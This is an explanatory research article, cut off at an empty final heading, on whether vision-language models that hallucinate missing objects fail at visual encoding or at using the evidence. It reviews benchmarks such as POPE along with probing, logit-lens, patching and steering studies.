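# Does a vision-language model fail to see what is missing, or see it and answer otherwise? Telling encoder failure from generation failure

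## How does an image become an answer, and where can the answer go wrong?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. VLMs caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about scenes. They share a characteristic mistake, called object hallucination, in which they assert an object, or part of one, that the image does not contain. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found it in most of the early models it tested, and the problem persists in newer ones. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released in 2026 on photographs of ordinary objects with one essential part erased. In only 40 to 70 percent of cases did the models report that the part was not visible.

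A wrong answer about a missing object has two broad explanations. Either the visual part of the model never encoded the object's absence, or it did and the language part still produced the wrong answer. The fix depends on which happened, because improving the vision component does little for a model that already has the right evidence.

Suppose a photograph shows a living room with a sofa, a rug and a side table, but no lamp. The model is asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" and answers "yes".

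### From the photograph to the visual tokens

Most open models chain together three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes this design. The encoder cuts the photograph into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many models use an encoder from the CLIP or SigLIP families, which developers train to match images with captions.

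In this design the encoder receives no text, so it processes the living room without any hint that lamps matter. The information needed to answer can already be lost at this stage, because the patch vectors may be much the same for this room and for an otherwise identical room with a small lamp in the corner. An object's size in the image affects how well the encoder preserves its presence. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered traffic scenes with and without a pedestrian, and could read the pedestrian's presence from the later encoder layers almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less well at 30 to 50.

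A smaller network, the projector, then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space, producing visual tokens. In the Qwen3-VL models (Qwen, 2025), a two-layer network compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token. This compression could discard the detail needed to answer the question.

How much information projectors destroy is harder to say. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours among the encoder's vectors before and after projection. Roughly half of the neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90 percent changed in Qwen2.5-VL. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the projected ones, and found that poorly reconstructed regions tended to coincide with wrong answers. But a change in neighbours doesn't always make retrieval worse.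 In a test of retrieving similar bird photographs, recall among the top five results fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent after LLaVA's projector, but rose from 11.7 to 26.4 percent after Qwen2.5-VL's, which had changed the most neighbours.

### From the visual tokens to "yes" or "no"

The language decoder receives the visual tokens, followed by the words of the question, as one sequence. At each position it holds a vector, the hidden state, and each layer updates that vector by adding the outputs of an attention step and a feed-forward network. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) stress in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

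*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the visual tokens come before the question, their hidden states cannot contain anything about the question at any layer. The model can therefore only compare the word "lamp" with the room later in the sequence, at the question's own tokens or at the last position, where it produces its answer.

Zhang and colleagues traced this route in four LLaVA models by blocking attention between chosen groups of positions and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. General information about the image passed into the question tokens in the lower layers, and information about the relevant objects followed in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the combined information passed to the last position. They analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their findings describe the route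 when it works. In the living room example, the visual tokens may hold everything needed to rule out a lamp, but attention may fail to carry that information to the last position.

Some newer models feed image features into the decoder at more than one point. Besides the main entry at the decoder's input, Qwen3-VL adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers, a variant of a design called DeepStack. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, fed the main entry and the later entries different versions of one photograph, with an object recoloured in only one of them. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the object only for the later entries changed 63 percent of answers about it, while recolouring it only for the main entry changed 5 percent. In the 8B and 32B versions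 of Qwen3-VL, recolouring for the main entry changed 65 to 74 percent of answers, and recolouring for the later entries changed none. So we can't tell from an architecture diagram which path decides an answer.

At the end, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score (its logit). For the lamp question two scores matter. Write *h* for the final hidden state, *u* for the row of the output matrix that belongs to "yes" and *v* for the row that belongs to "no". The margin between them is

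*m* = (*u* − *v*) · *h*

and, as long as no third word wins, the model answers "yes" when *m* is positive. Since *h* is itself a sum of what all the layers added, the margin is (leaving aside a normalisation step) a sum of contributions too. As a simplification, sort them into three: *m* = *e* + *p* + *b*, where *e* is the visual evidence that arrives, *p* the language prior and *b* the response bias.

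The language prior is the answer the decoder would favour from the words alone. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) calls removing the image from the prompt the cleanest way to measure it, with a uniform grey picture as the substitute if a model returns nothing without an image. In the no-image tests of *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused to answer. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions on spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 on counting.

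Response bias is a general tendency to give one answer, whatever the image shows and whatever object the question names. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 was right on 95 percent of questions whose answer was "yes" and 48 percent of those whose answer was "no". A bias towards "yes" would produce that gap, but so would weak evidence that the named object is absent.

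### One wrong answer, several faults

Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Negative values favour "no", and the first row is a model that works.

| What happens in the model | Evidence *e* | Prior *p* | Bias *b* | Margin *m* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | −3 | +1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | no |
| The encoder never captures the absence | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | yes |
| The projector destroys the evidence | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | yes |
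| Attention fails to route the evidence | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | yes |
| A strong language prior outweighs it | −3 | +4 | +0.5 | +1.5 | yes |
| A strong response bias swamps it | −3 | +1 | +3.5 | +1.5 | yes |

Five faults give the same "yes" with the same confidence, so neither the answer nor its probability shows which fault caused it. Three of the five also have the same breakdown at the answer position and differ only at earlier stages.

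An *encoding failure* means that the visual tokens reaching the decoder do not contain the evidence needed for the right answer in usable form, whether because the encoder missed the absence or because the projector lost the evidence. A *use failure* means that the evidence is encoded but the answer does not reflect it, whatever the cause. *Decoder override* is a use failure in which a competing signal in the language decoder, such as a language prior or a response bias, outweighs the encoded evidence.

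Not every use failure is an override, though many titles and abstracts suggest it is. When attention fails to route the evidence, the evidence never competes with a rival signal. Evidence can also arrive and go unused. Theodoridis and colleagues asked small models which of a truck's indicator lights was on. For InternVL3.5 at five metres, a simple classifier could recover the correct side almost perfectly from the hidden state at the last position, while the model's own answers were close to chance. They attribute such cases to a poor match between the visual information and the language space, which requires no rival signal. To establish an override, one has to show that a rival signal was present as well as the visual evidence.

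A wrong answer that agrees with the prior does not prove that the prior overrode visual evidence. If the encoding contains no evidence either way, even a mild prior of +1 determines the answer. The failure is then in the encoding, but the answer looks the same as one where the prior outweighed the evidence.

The literature has several names for this pair, and their definitions do not fully match. Theodoridis and colleagues write of perceptual and cognitive failure, Veikherman and colleagues of visual-representation and visual-utilization failure. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) use the two terms in their title, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) draws the same contrast in its title. If the lamp evidence is in the visual tokens but never reaches the last position, the error is a use failure on the definitions above. Veikherman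 and colleagues would also count it as a utilization failure, because they look for evidence in the visual tokens. Theodoridis and colleagues would count it as perceptual, because they compare the model's answers with what they can read at the last position of the final layer. "Arbitration failure" is narrower than use failure and covers only overrides, in which encoded evidence loses to a prior. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

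### POPE, the standard test

Much of the evidence on object hallucination comes from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It consists of yes/no questions about whether an object, such as a lamp, is in a photograph. The original set has 500 photographs with six questions each, half about present objects and half about absent ones. Three versions differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them at random, the popular version uses the objects most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the picture, as a lamp might with a sofa.

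Accuracy depends on how the absent objects are chosen. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in Li and colleagues' test, scored 88.7 percent on the random set, 81.4 on the popular set and 74.4 on the adversarial set. Response bias also affects the scores. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial sets, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent and its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 66.7. Because a model that ignores the picture can get an F1 in the sixties, a POPE score means little without the share of "yes" answers.

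Researchers now often use an extended version of POPE, described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), that has three image collections and 27,000 question-answer pairs. POPE scores have risen, and in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine top-ranked pairings of encoder and language model reach about 85 to 92.

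*Not Blind but Silenced* says that the adversarial set targets a model's reliance on language priors. That claim is hasty if a "language prior" is an expectation based on the text alone. A model that expects a lamp because there is a sofa must first have detected the sofa in the image, so a test without the image would miss that expectation. The association between sofas and lamps might be in the decoder, where it competes with the visual evidence. It might equally be in the encoder, whose vectors for a living room without a lamp could resemble those for living rooms in general. A drop in performance on the adversarial set could therefore come from either component.

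### Tools for looking inside

Answers alone do not show where the fault lies, so researchers examine the hidden states. They train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, on these vectors. For the lamp, one would collect many photographs of rooms with and without lamps, record the hidden states at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of their entries that is positive when there is a lamp. If the probe also works on new photographs, the presence of a lamp can be read from that layer, though this alone does not show that the model uses that information.

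The *logit lens*, which needs no training, passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's own output layer to show which words would be most likely if the model had to answer at that point. Applied to the last position at each layer, it can show whether "no" was ever the leading answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used it to compare "blue" with "yellow" across the layers of models given a picture of a blue banana.

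Papers often grade a probe, or the model's own yes/no margin, by *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so a constant response bias, which shifts every margin by the same amount, doesn't change it. A model that answers "yes" to everything can still have a high AUROC if its "yes" is reliably stronger when the lamp is there.

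Two other tools change the model's computation. In *activation patching*, researchers copy hidden states from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. For example, they might copy states from the run on a room with a lamp into the run on the room without one. If the output changes, the copied states carry information that the answer depends on. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the hidden states during a run to push the output in one direction. A common choice is the average hidden state for images with the object minus the average for images without it. Subtracting that vector should push the answer towards "no", if the decoder responds to that direction.

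## What would it mean for a model to encode an absence?

If a photograph of a living room includes a green sofa, some of the image patches are green, and the encoder can carry that color forward in their vectors. A missing lamp has no patches of its own, and nothing about the wall or carpet shows that a lamp is missing. The room also lacks a cello, a fire engine and most other objects. An encoder with a separate feature for each missing object would have to activate nearly all of those features for nearly every photograph.

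The psychologist Matan Mazor likewise argues in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* that, in most people, neurons that responded to the absence of cats would fire constantly, as would neurons for the absence of zebra stripes, blue feathers and one's grandmother. An absence becomes worth representing only when a question, search or expectation picks out the missing thing.

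### How people notice that something is missing

Philosophers disagree about whether people see absences or infer them. Farennikova (2013), in *Seeing absence*, argues that we can literally see them, as when you return to a café table where you left your laptop and notice at once that it is gone. On her account, the visual system compares a template of the expected object with the scene, and a mismatch produces the experience of absence. She denies that this would let anyone see the absence of a tiger in their office just by imagining one. Idle imagining is not enough, she argues, but a detection task is, because it produces mismatches spontaneously. The question "Is there a lamp in this image?" is a detection task of this kind.

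Mazor replies that a mismatch is not enough. If a waiter is blocking your view of the table, or you left your glasses inside, what you see doesn't match the template of a laptop on a table, yet you don't conclude that the laptop is gone. To conclude that, you also need to believe that you would have seen the laptop if it were there. A defender of the template account can say that the template changes when the view is blocked, but Mazor answers that adjusting it this way already requires a model of one's own perception.

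Some behavioural evidence fits this view. People tend to be slower and less confident when they report that a target is absent, even when they are right. In *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, Schipper and Mazor had people look for letters in moving visual noise. Their confidence that no letter was there followed their beliefs about how visible a letter would have been, not how visible letters really were.

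Not every "no" needs this kind of reasoning. Mazor, borrowing from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, distinguishes claims that can have positive evidence against them from claims that usually have it only in their favor. A phone showing 3:30 is positive evidence against "it is not yet 3 pm", but there is usually no such evidence against "I have met this person before". The same distinction applies to claims about pictures. A dog lying in a meadow is positive evidence that the dog is not lying on a bed, but a sofa and a rug don't rule out a lamp.

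For a VLM, weak evidence of a lamp supports answering "no" only to the extent that a real lamp would have produced strong evidence. A low score is good evidence that there is no floor lamp beside the sofa, but much weaker evidence that there is no small lamp in a dark corner.

### Three things "encoded" can mean

Here *V* denotes the visual tokens and *X* the thing named in the question. A claim that the model has encoded the absence of *X* could mean any of three things.

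Encoding an absence could mean that the model has *sufficient features*, so that some function of *V* and *X* gives the right answer. Rooms with lamps must produce different visual tokens from rooms without them, but nothing in *V* has to represent a missing lamp. A linear probe trained on photographs of rooms can be one such function, though only for questions about lamps.

A stronger claim is that the model computes a *mismatch signal*. When it processes the word *X* along with the image, some hidden state takes a different value if *X* is missing from the image. In the most general version, the signal is the same for every word, so one direction in the hidden states marks both "lamp" in a room without lamps and "bed" in a picture of a meadow.

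The strongest claim is that the mismatch signal *reaches the answer position*, where it can contribute to the margin between "yes" and "no".

In *Distinguishing absence of awareness from awareness of absence*, Mazor and Fleming (2020) describe "a representation of absence that is more than the absence of a representation" in human perception. The same distinction applies to models. A mismatch signal is a representation of absence, whereas sufficient features may be only the absence of a representation, since the visual tokens contain nothing lamp-like.

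A model could answer correctly without any mismatch signal, so a correct "no" doesn't prove that it encoded the absence. It might answer "no" by default and switch to "yes" only when it detects a lamp. It would then be right about the living room without representing the lamp's absence anywhere.

An error is an encoding failure if the visual tokens lack sufficient features to determine that the object is absent. It is a use failure if the tokens have those features but the mismatch signal never forms, or forms but never reaches the answer position. "The model sees that the lamp is missing" could mean that the features are sufficient, that the mismatch signal forms, or that the signal reaches the answer position. Evidence for the first is much easier to get than evidence for the other two.

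### What image-text encoders do with "no"

CLIP and its relatives score a picture against a caption by the cosine of the angle between an image vector and a text vector, and they handle negation badly. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25 percent, OpenAI's CLIP was right 69.1 percent of the time when the correct caption was a positive statement and 6.8 percent when it contained only a negation. A score that far below chance indicates a systematic error. CLIP tends to favour captions that mention things in the picture, so for a photograph with a tennis racket and no car it chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over the true statement that there is no car.

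One might conclude that CLIP's image features contain nothing about absence. Pokhrel and colleagues show that this is wrong. They left both encoders frozen and changed only the scoring. For "no toaster" they measure how strongly the picture matches "toaster", a presence score *s*, and reflect it around a reference level *c*:

score for "no toaster" = 2*c* − *s*

If *c* is 0.2, a picture with a presence score of 0.3 gets 0.1 for "no toaster", and one with a presence score of 0.1 gets 0.3. The best version replaces the fixed *c* with the average presence score of all the objects the competing captions mention. Together with some other changes to the scoring, this raised the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the LAION-2B collection from 24.8 to 82.4 percent. So the features often held enough information to pick the right caption, but the usual way of matching captions failed to use it.

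Pokhrel and colleagues fitted the fixed reference level on a separate collection of photographs, using a detector to label which objects were present. This level serves the same purpose as Mazor's extra premise, because it sets how strong the evidence should be before an object counts as present.

The method also works only for existence. It can find a bowl without determining whether the fruit is in it, or a skier without determining whether the skier is looking at the camera. Reflection also can't correct a weak presence score. When Luo and colleagues gave three object detectors the name of an essential part that had been erased from photographs, none separated the edited images from the originals with an AUROC above 0.64.

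Researchers disagree about how fundamental CLIP's trouble with negation is. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plots CLIP's text vectors and finds that "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lie close together. *SpaceVLM* (2025) argues that models like CLIP cannot represent negation with a single vector, however much data they are fine-tuned on. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and steers CLIP along it to handle negated queries better without fine-tuning.

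These positions are partly compatible. If the task is only to rank pictures for "no toaster", a vector pointing away from "toaster" is enough, because 2*c* − *s* falls as *s* rises for any *c*. The constant matters when "no toaster" is scored against an ordinary caption such as "a kitchen", and plain cosine similarity doesn't include one.

Denying something that is in the picture also differs from denying something plausible that isn't. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) tests the two separately and finds that pretrained CLIP models do poorly on both.

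These scores don't carry over to VLMs. A VLM built on CLIP normally keeps the image encoder and drops the text encoder, so the language decoder reads the question. A question like "Is there a lamp in this image?" also contains no negation. Sammani and colleagues use multimodal language models to judge CLIP's results, reasoning that such models typically do well at simple yes/no questions about images. CLIP's 6.8 percent score measures how well it matches captions to pictures, so it is very weak evidence about what the visual tokens contain.

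A more direct test is to take the image encoder out of a VLM and probe it. Mohammadi, in *Where Does Negation Understanding Break Down in Generative Vision-Language Models?*, designs this test for the medical model LLaVA-Med. For each of thirteen findings, such as edema, a linear probe is trained on the frozen image vectors of a balanced set of chest X-rays with and without the finding. Accurate probes would suggest that mistakes about absent findings arise mainly on the language side. The abstract reports no accuracies, so the question is still open for X-rays.

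### Where a mismatch signal can form

The order of the prompt limits where a VLM can compute a mismatch. Take a sequence of visual tokens followed by text tokens. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) writes the attention step as

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d* + *M*) *V*, where *M*ᵢⱼ = 0 if *j* ≤ *i* and −∞ otherwise.

The product *QK*ᵀ scores how relevant position *j* is to position *i*, and *V* stands for the value vectors, the content that each position passes on. The causal mask sets the score to −∞ wherever *j* comes after *i*. The softmax turns that score into a weight of zero, so no position receives anything from a later one.

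When the image comes before the question, the causal mask stops the visual tokens from attending to the question at any layer, as Veikherman and colleagues noted. The visual tokens' hidden states are therefore the same whether the user asks about a lamp or a giraffe, so they cannot encode that the object asked about is missing. That signal can form no earlier than the word "lamp" in the question.

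Some decoders relax the causal mask within the image. In Gemma-3, for example, image tokens attend to each other in both directions (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026, *Ask Twice, Look Twice*). This doesn't affect the argument, because the question comes after the image, so image tokens still can't attend to it.

Visual tokens could still encode an absence that the picture itself makes conspicuous. Mazor gives the example of a missing J between I and K, which stands out because the reader expects that exact letter. A chair with three legs may be a similar case. A living room without a lamp probably isn't, since many living rooms have no lamp in view.

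It is unclear how the word "lamp" could register an absence by attending to patches if no patch represents the absence. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suspect that transformers in general have trouble attending to what is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, they gave language models a text and a copy with lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. Three models from early 2025 found lines inserted into poems almost perfectly but did far worse at naming omitted ones. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7 percent on average. This fits the idea that attention needs something to attend to, although comparing two long documents is quite different from looking for a lamp.

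Attention can register an absence indirectly, though. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes "absence rules" in language models. A feature activates when attention lands on a key token, but a distractor token, if present, draws attention away and suppresses the feature. In one example the distractor is "twitter", so the feature's activity implicitly encodes that "twitter" has not appeared.

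The same arithmetic would work for a lamp. Suppose that at the word "lamp", an attention head divides its attention between a default token, which has a score of 2 and contributes +1, and the most lamp-like patch, which has a score of *s* and contributes −1. The head's output is

(exp 2 − exp *s*) / (exp 2 + exp *s*).

*s* might be 5 when the room has a lamp and −1 when it doesn't. The head would then output about −0.9 with the lamp and about +0.9 without it. These numbers are invented, and VLMs may encode absence some other way, but a head can in principle produce a positive signal for a missing lamp even though no patch represents the gap.

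There is some evidence that when the image comes before the question, the model gathers information about the image at the question's tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes/no items, blocking attention from the answer position to chosen parts of the prompt. With the question last, blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking attention to the image had no effect. The answer position apparently got the image information it needed from tokens after the image that had already attended to it. This agrees with the route that Zhang and colleagues traced in the LLaVA models.

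### Putting the question first

If the question comes before the image, it can affect the visual tokens. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) tested this in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B simple images of coloured shapes after questions such as "Is there a circle shape in the image?". A linear probe on one shape's visual tokens could predict whether that shape matched the question. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Without the question, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, even if the prompt described the shapes.

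They then extracted this mark as a vector by taking a shape's hidden states when it matched and subtracting its hidden states when it didn't. Adding the vector to a non-matching shape could turn a correct "no" into "yes", and subtracting it from a matching shape could turn "yes" into "no". In Qwen2.5-VL, the interventions succeeded almost every time on the yes/no and spatial tasks and about 60 percent of the time on counting. The vectors also worked on real photographs.

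Song and colleagues found that the visual tokens mark a match, which is different from encoding an absence. When the image has no circle, no shape carries the mark, and the model may answer "no" by default. Putting the question first makes a mismatch signal at the visual tokens possible, but their experiments don't show that one exists.

Putting the question first also lowered accuracy in four of the five models that Abhinandan and colleagues tested. On NaturalBench, a set of adversarial questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0 percent of question groups entirely right with the question first and 35.1 percent with it last. The visual tokens did shift towards the question's concepts, but the answer position's attention to the question fell by more than half. The pattern in the blocking experiment reversed when the question came first. Cutting off the question then had no effect, while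 cutting off the image lowered the score by 9.6 points. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) copied hidden states from image-first runs into question-first runs and found that this repair worked mainly in a narrow band of middle layers.

LLaVA-1.5-7B was affected most. It scored 87.1 percent on POPE with the question last, but when the question came first, it answered "yes" to everything and scored 50.0 percent.

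### Neurons that respond to words the picture doesn't support

Kim and colleagues conducted the most direct search for a mismatch signal, working mainly with LLaVA-1.5. They built a dataset called VA-QA from 600 pairs of images that differ only in the subject, the verb or the object. In one pair, a dog lies in a meadow in the first image and on a bed in the second. Each image comes with a yes/no question that fits it, another that fits its partner, and an open question that does not name the element that differs, such as "What is the dog lying on?"

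LLaVA-1.5 answered 88.6 percent of the open questions correctly and 71.5 percent of the yes/no questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model understands the picture but is misled by words for things that aren't there. The comparison understates their case, because the 71.5 percent includes questions whose answer is "yes", and none of those contain such a word. Accuracy on the "no" questions, which do, was 48.0 percent.

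Still, VA-QA is easier than the lamp question in one respect. The missing bed always has a visible replacement, the meadow, which is positive evidence against the bed. A model can therefore do well on the open questions without inferring anything from a lack of evidence.

To find the signal, Kim and colleagues recorded neurons in the feed-forward networks at the word that differs between the two images ("meadow" or "bed"). They collected each neuron's activations for words the picture supports and for words it doesn't, sorted both sets into bins, and measured how little the two distributions overlap:

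*S* = 1 − Σₖ √(*p*ₖ *q*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of supported and unsupported words that fall into bin *k*. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With two bins, a neuron whose activation is low for 90 percent of supported words and high for 90 percent of unsupported ones scores 0.4. Neurons with high scores were most common in the middle layers.

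Activations for two different words that the picture didn't support resembled each other more than activations for the same word paired with a picture that supports it and one that doesn't. A general mismatch signal should produce this pattern, which appears at the question's tokens.

Kim and colleagues then changed the activity of the top 100 neurons in each of nine middle layers, about a quarter of one percent of all the feed-forward neurons. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on "no" questions from 48.0 to 41.5 percent, while doubling their activity instead raised it to 50.5 percent. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons changed accuracy by no more than half a point.

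So the neurons have a small effect on the answer. Most correct "no" answers stayed correct when they were zeroed, and doubling their activity corrected few of the errors. The results also fit neurons that merely push every answer towards "no". Zeroing such neurons would shift all answers towards "yes", and accuracy on "yes" questions did rise slightly, from 95.2 to 96.0 percent. The recordings show that the neurons' activity depends on the picture, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that this dependence changes the answers.

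Another problem is that Kim and colleagues chose the neurons using only correctly answered questions. A neuron that fires only when the model is about to say "no" would easily pass that selection, but it would not fire when the model wrongly says "yes". They address this in an appendix by plotting the neurons' activity against the model's probability of answering "no". For unsupported words, the activity stays high even on wrong answers, while the probability of "no" stays low. In those cases, a mismatch signal forms at the question's tokens but does not determine the answer.

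### What the detector adds

Kim and colleagues also used these neurons to correct the model. They trained a small classifier on the neurons' activations to detect unsupported words. They call it linear in the main text but describe a network with a hidden layer of 128 units in the appendix. The classifier's result replaces the model's own answer, with "no" if it flags a word in the question and "yes" otherwise.

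| Model and test | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, VA-QA | 95.2 → 89.5 | 48.0 → 77.5 | 71.6 → 83.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE adversarial | 90.7 → 78.2 | 68.8 → 91.5 | 79.8 → 84.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE random | 90.7 → 78.7 | 88.6 → 97.5 | 89.7 → 88.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, VA-QA | 87.3 → 87.6 | 72.7 → 86.7 | 80.0 → 87.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, POPE adversarial | 84.6 → 76.5 | 89.1 → 94.5 | 86.8 → 85.5 |

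For all six models in the main comparison, accuracy on POPE rose on questions whose correct answer is "no" and fell on those whose correct answer is "yes". Part of the improvement therefore comes just from answering "no" more often. That helps a model that answers "yes" too often, as LLaVA-1.5 does on the adversarial set. Qwen2-VL's answers were closer to balanced to begin with, and its overall accuracy fell on all three versions of POPE.

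We can also use the detector's figures to roughly estimate how often the signal is readable when LLaVA-1.5 gets a "no" question wrong. The detector caught 77.5 percent of unsupported words across all "no" questions, of which LLaVA-1.5 answered 48 percent correctly. In Kim and colleagues' check on correctly answered questions, it caught 94 percent. If that rate holds here, the detector caught about 62 percent of the unsupported words on the questions LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. That is well below 94 percent, but well above the detector's false-alarm rate of about 10 percent on "yes" questions. On this estimate, the signal was readable in most of the wrong answers, but in a sizeable minority it was missing or too weak for the detector.

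### A model that says yes to every lamp

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the lamp question itself. When asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs without one, the model answered "yes" every time. It also answered "yes" all 39 times when the lamp was there.

The author then read the hidden states at the 576 visual tokens with a Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it scores every word in the vocabulary, but it does so by estimating how a small change in a hidden state would affect the words the model produces now or later. Words for objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 out of 32,000 vocabulary entries. "Lamp" had a median rank of 111 when the question asked about it. Words for absent objects that the question didn't mention had a median rank of 430.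 A plain logit lens gave the same ordering.

The model did almost perfectly on the same images when it had to say which of two things was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog, instead. It was right 38 times out of 39 with the options in one order and 37 out of 39 in the other. In two of the three misses it answered "Dalmatian" instead of "dog", so the only real mistake was calling a phone a car.

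The ranks are evidence of sufficient features. They don't show a mismatch signal, since nothing at the visual tokens marks the lamp as missing and "lamp" is only less readable than the objects in view. Rank 111 is still in the top 0.5% of the vocabulary, so it indicates that there is no lamp only when compared with the rank near 16 that a real lamp would have had. The forced choice doesn't require this comparison, because the model only has to pick whichever object has more support. It could even ignore the lamp and name the object that is in the image.

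The paper concludes that the model contains the evidence but a bias towards "yes" swamps it, and denies that the evidence is overridden. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because this report counts a response bias that outweighs encoded evidence as decoder override. But the bias may not be swamping the evidence either. The paper also measures how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" at the answer position in each layer. If the evidence had reached that position and been outweighed by a large bias, the lean should have been weaker for absent objects than for present ones. It was almost the same for both across the layers, which suggests that little of the evidence got that far.

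The study is small, with one model from 2023, 39 core images and 13 categories of object, but the order of the prompt is a bigger problem. The author notes that the question came before the image. The rise in rank from 430 to 111 fits that, since naming the lamp can only affect visual tokens that come after it. Abhinandan and colleagues found that the same model answered "yes" to everything in this order, and recovered when they moved the question to the end. Much of the 39 out of 39 may therefore be due to the question's position, and the result is weak evidence of how LLaVA-1.5 handles a missing lamp in the image-first order that its developers recommend.

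## What can a probe of the hidden states establish?

Most claims that a VLM "sees but does not say" rest on finding that a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers. Researchers train a linear probe on a model's hidden states and find that it can separate rooms with lamps from rooms without them. When asked about the same rooms, the model often reports a lamp that isn't there. The researchers conclude that the information was still present after encoding and that the error arises later.

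To show that the model encodes what is missing but answers otherwise, a probe must do more than outperform the model's answers. It must decode the fact that the question asks about, and that information must come from the hidden states rather than from the probe's training labels. The probe must also succeed on the photographs that the model gets wrong, which a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee. Finally, the fact must be in a form, and at a position, that the rest of the model can use.

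### Information that is present and information that is readable

The information is almost always present. A photograph file contains everything needed to tell whether there is a lamp, before any network has processed it. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about its source. The decoder receives the photograph only through the features that the encoder passes on (in Qwen3-VL, these include the intermediate features added to the first decoder layers), so its hidden states can't hold more information about the lamp than those features did.

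A probe still sometimes does better on a later layer, because computation can change the form of the information. Suppose an encoder describes each room with two numbers, *a* and *b*, each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1, and there is a lamp exactly when the two are equal. A logistic regression on *a* and *b*, the usual kind of linear probe, can do no better than give every room a 50 percent chance of having a lamp. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 with a lamp and −1 without one, and the same kind of probe is right every time.

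Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family 𝒱 of permitted readers, such as all linear probes, and define the information about *Y* that this family can use in *X* as

*I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*𝒱(*Y*) − *H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

A reader's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the right answer. *H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average surprise any reader in the family can reach with *X*, and *H*𝒱(*Y*) is the lowest without *X*. In the example, linear probes can use 0 bits before the multiplication and 1 bit after it, although an unrestricted reader could use 1 bit both before and after.

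An encoding failure means that the encoder doesn't supply the evidence in a form the rest of the VLM can use. Nobody knows exactly what the rest of the VLM can compute, so a linear probe is an imperfect stand-in for it. The probe may miss features that the decoder can unpack, or find a pattern that the decoder never learned to use. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues) tested the first possibility by blocking parts of the decoder's attention in three CLIP-based models. It found that CLIP's features already give the decoder "ready-to-read" semantic information, but that the decoder can also make up for weaker features.

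### What the probe learns for itself

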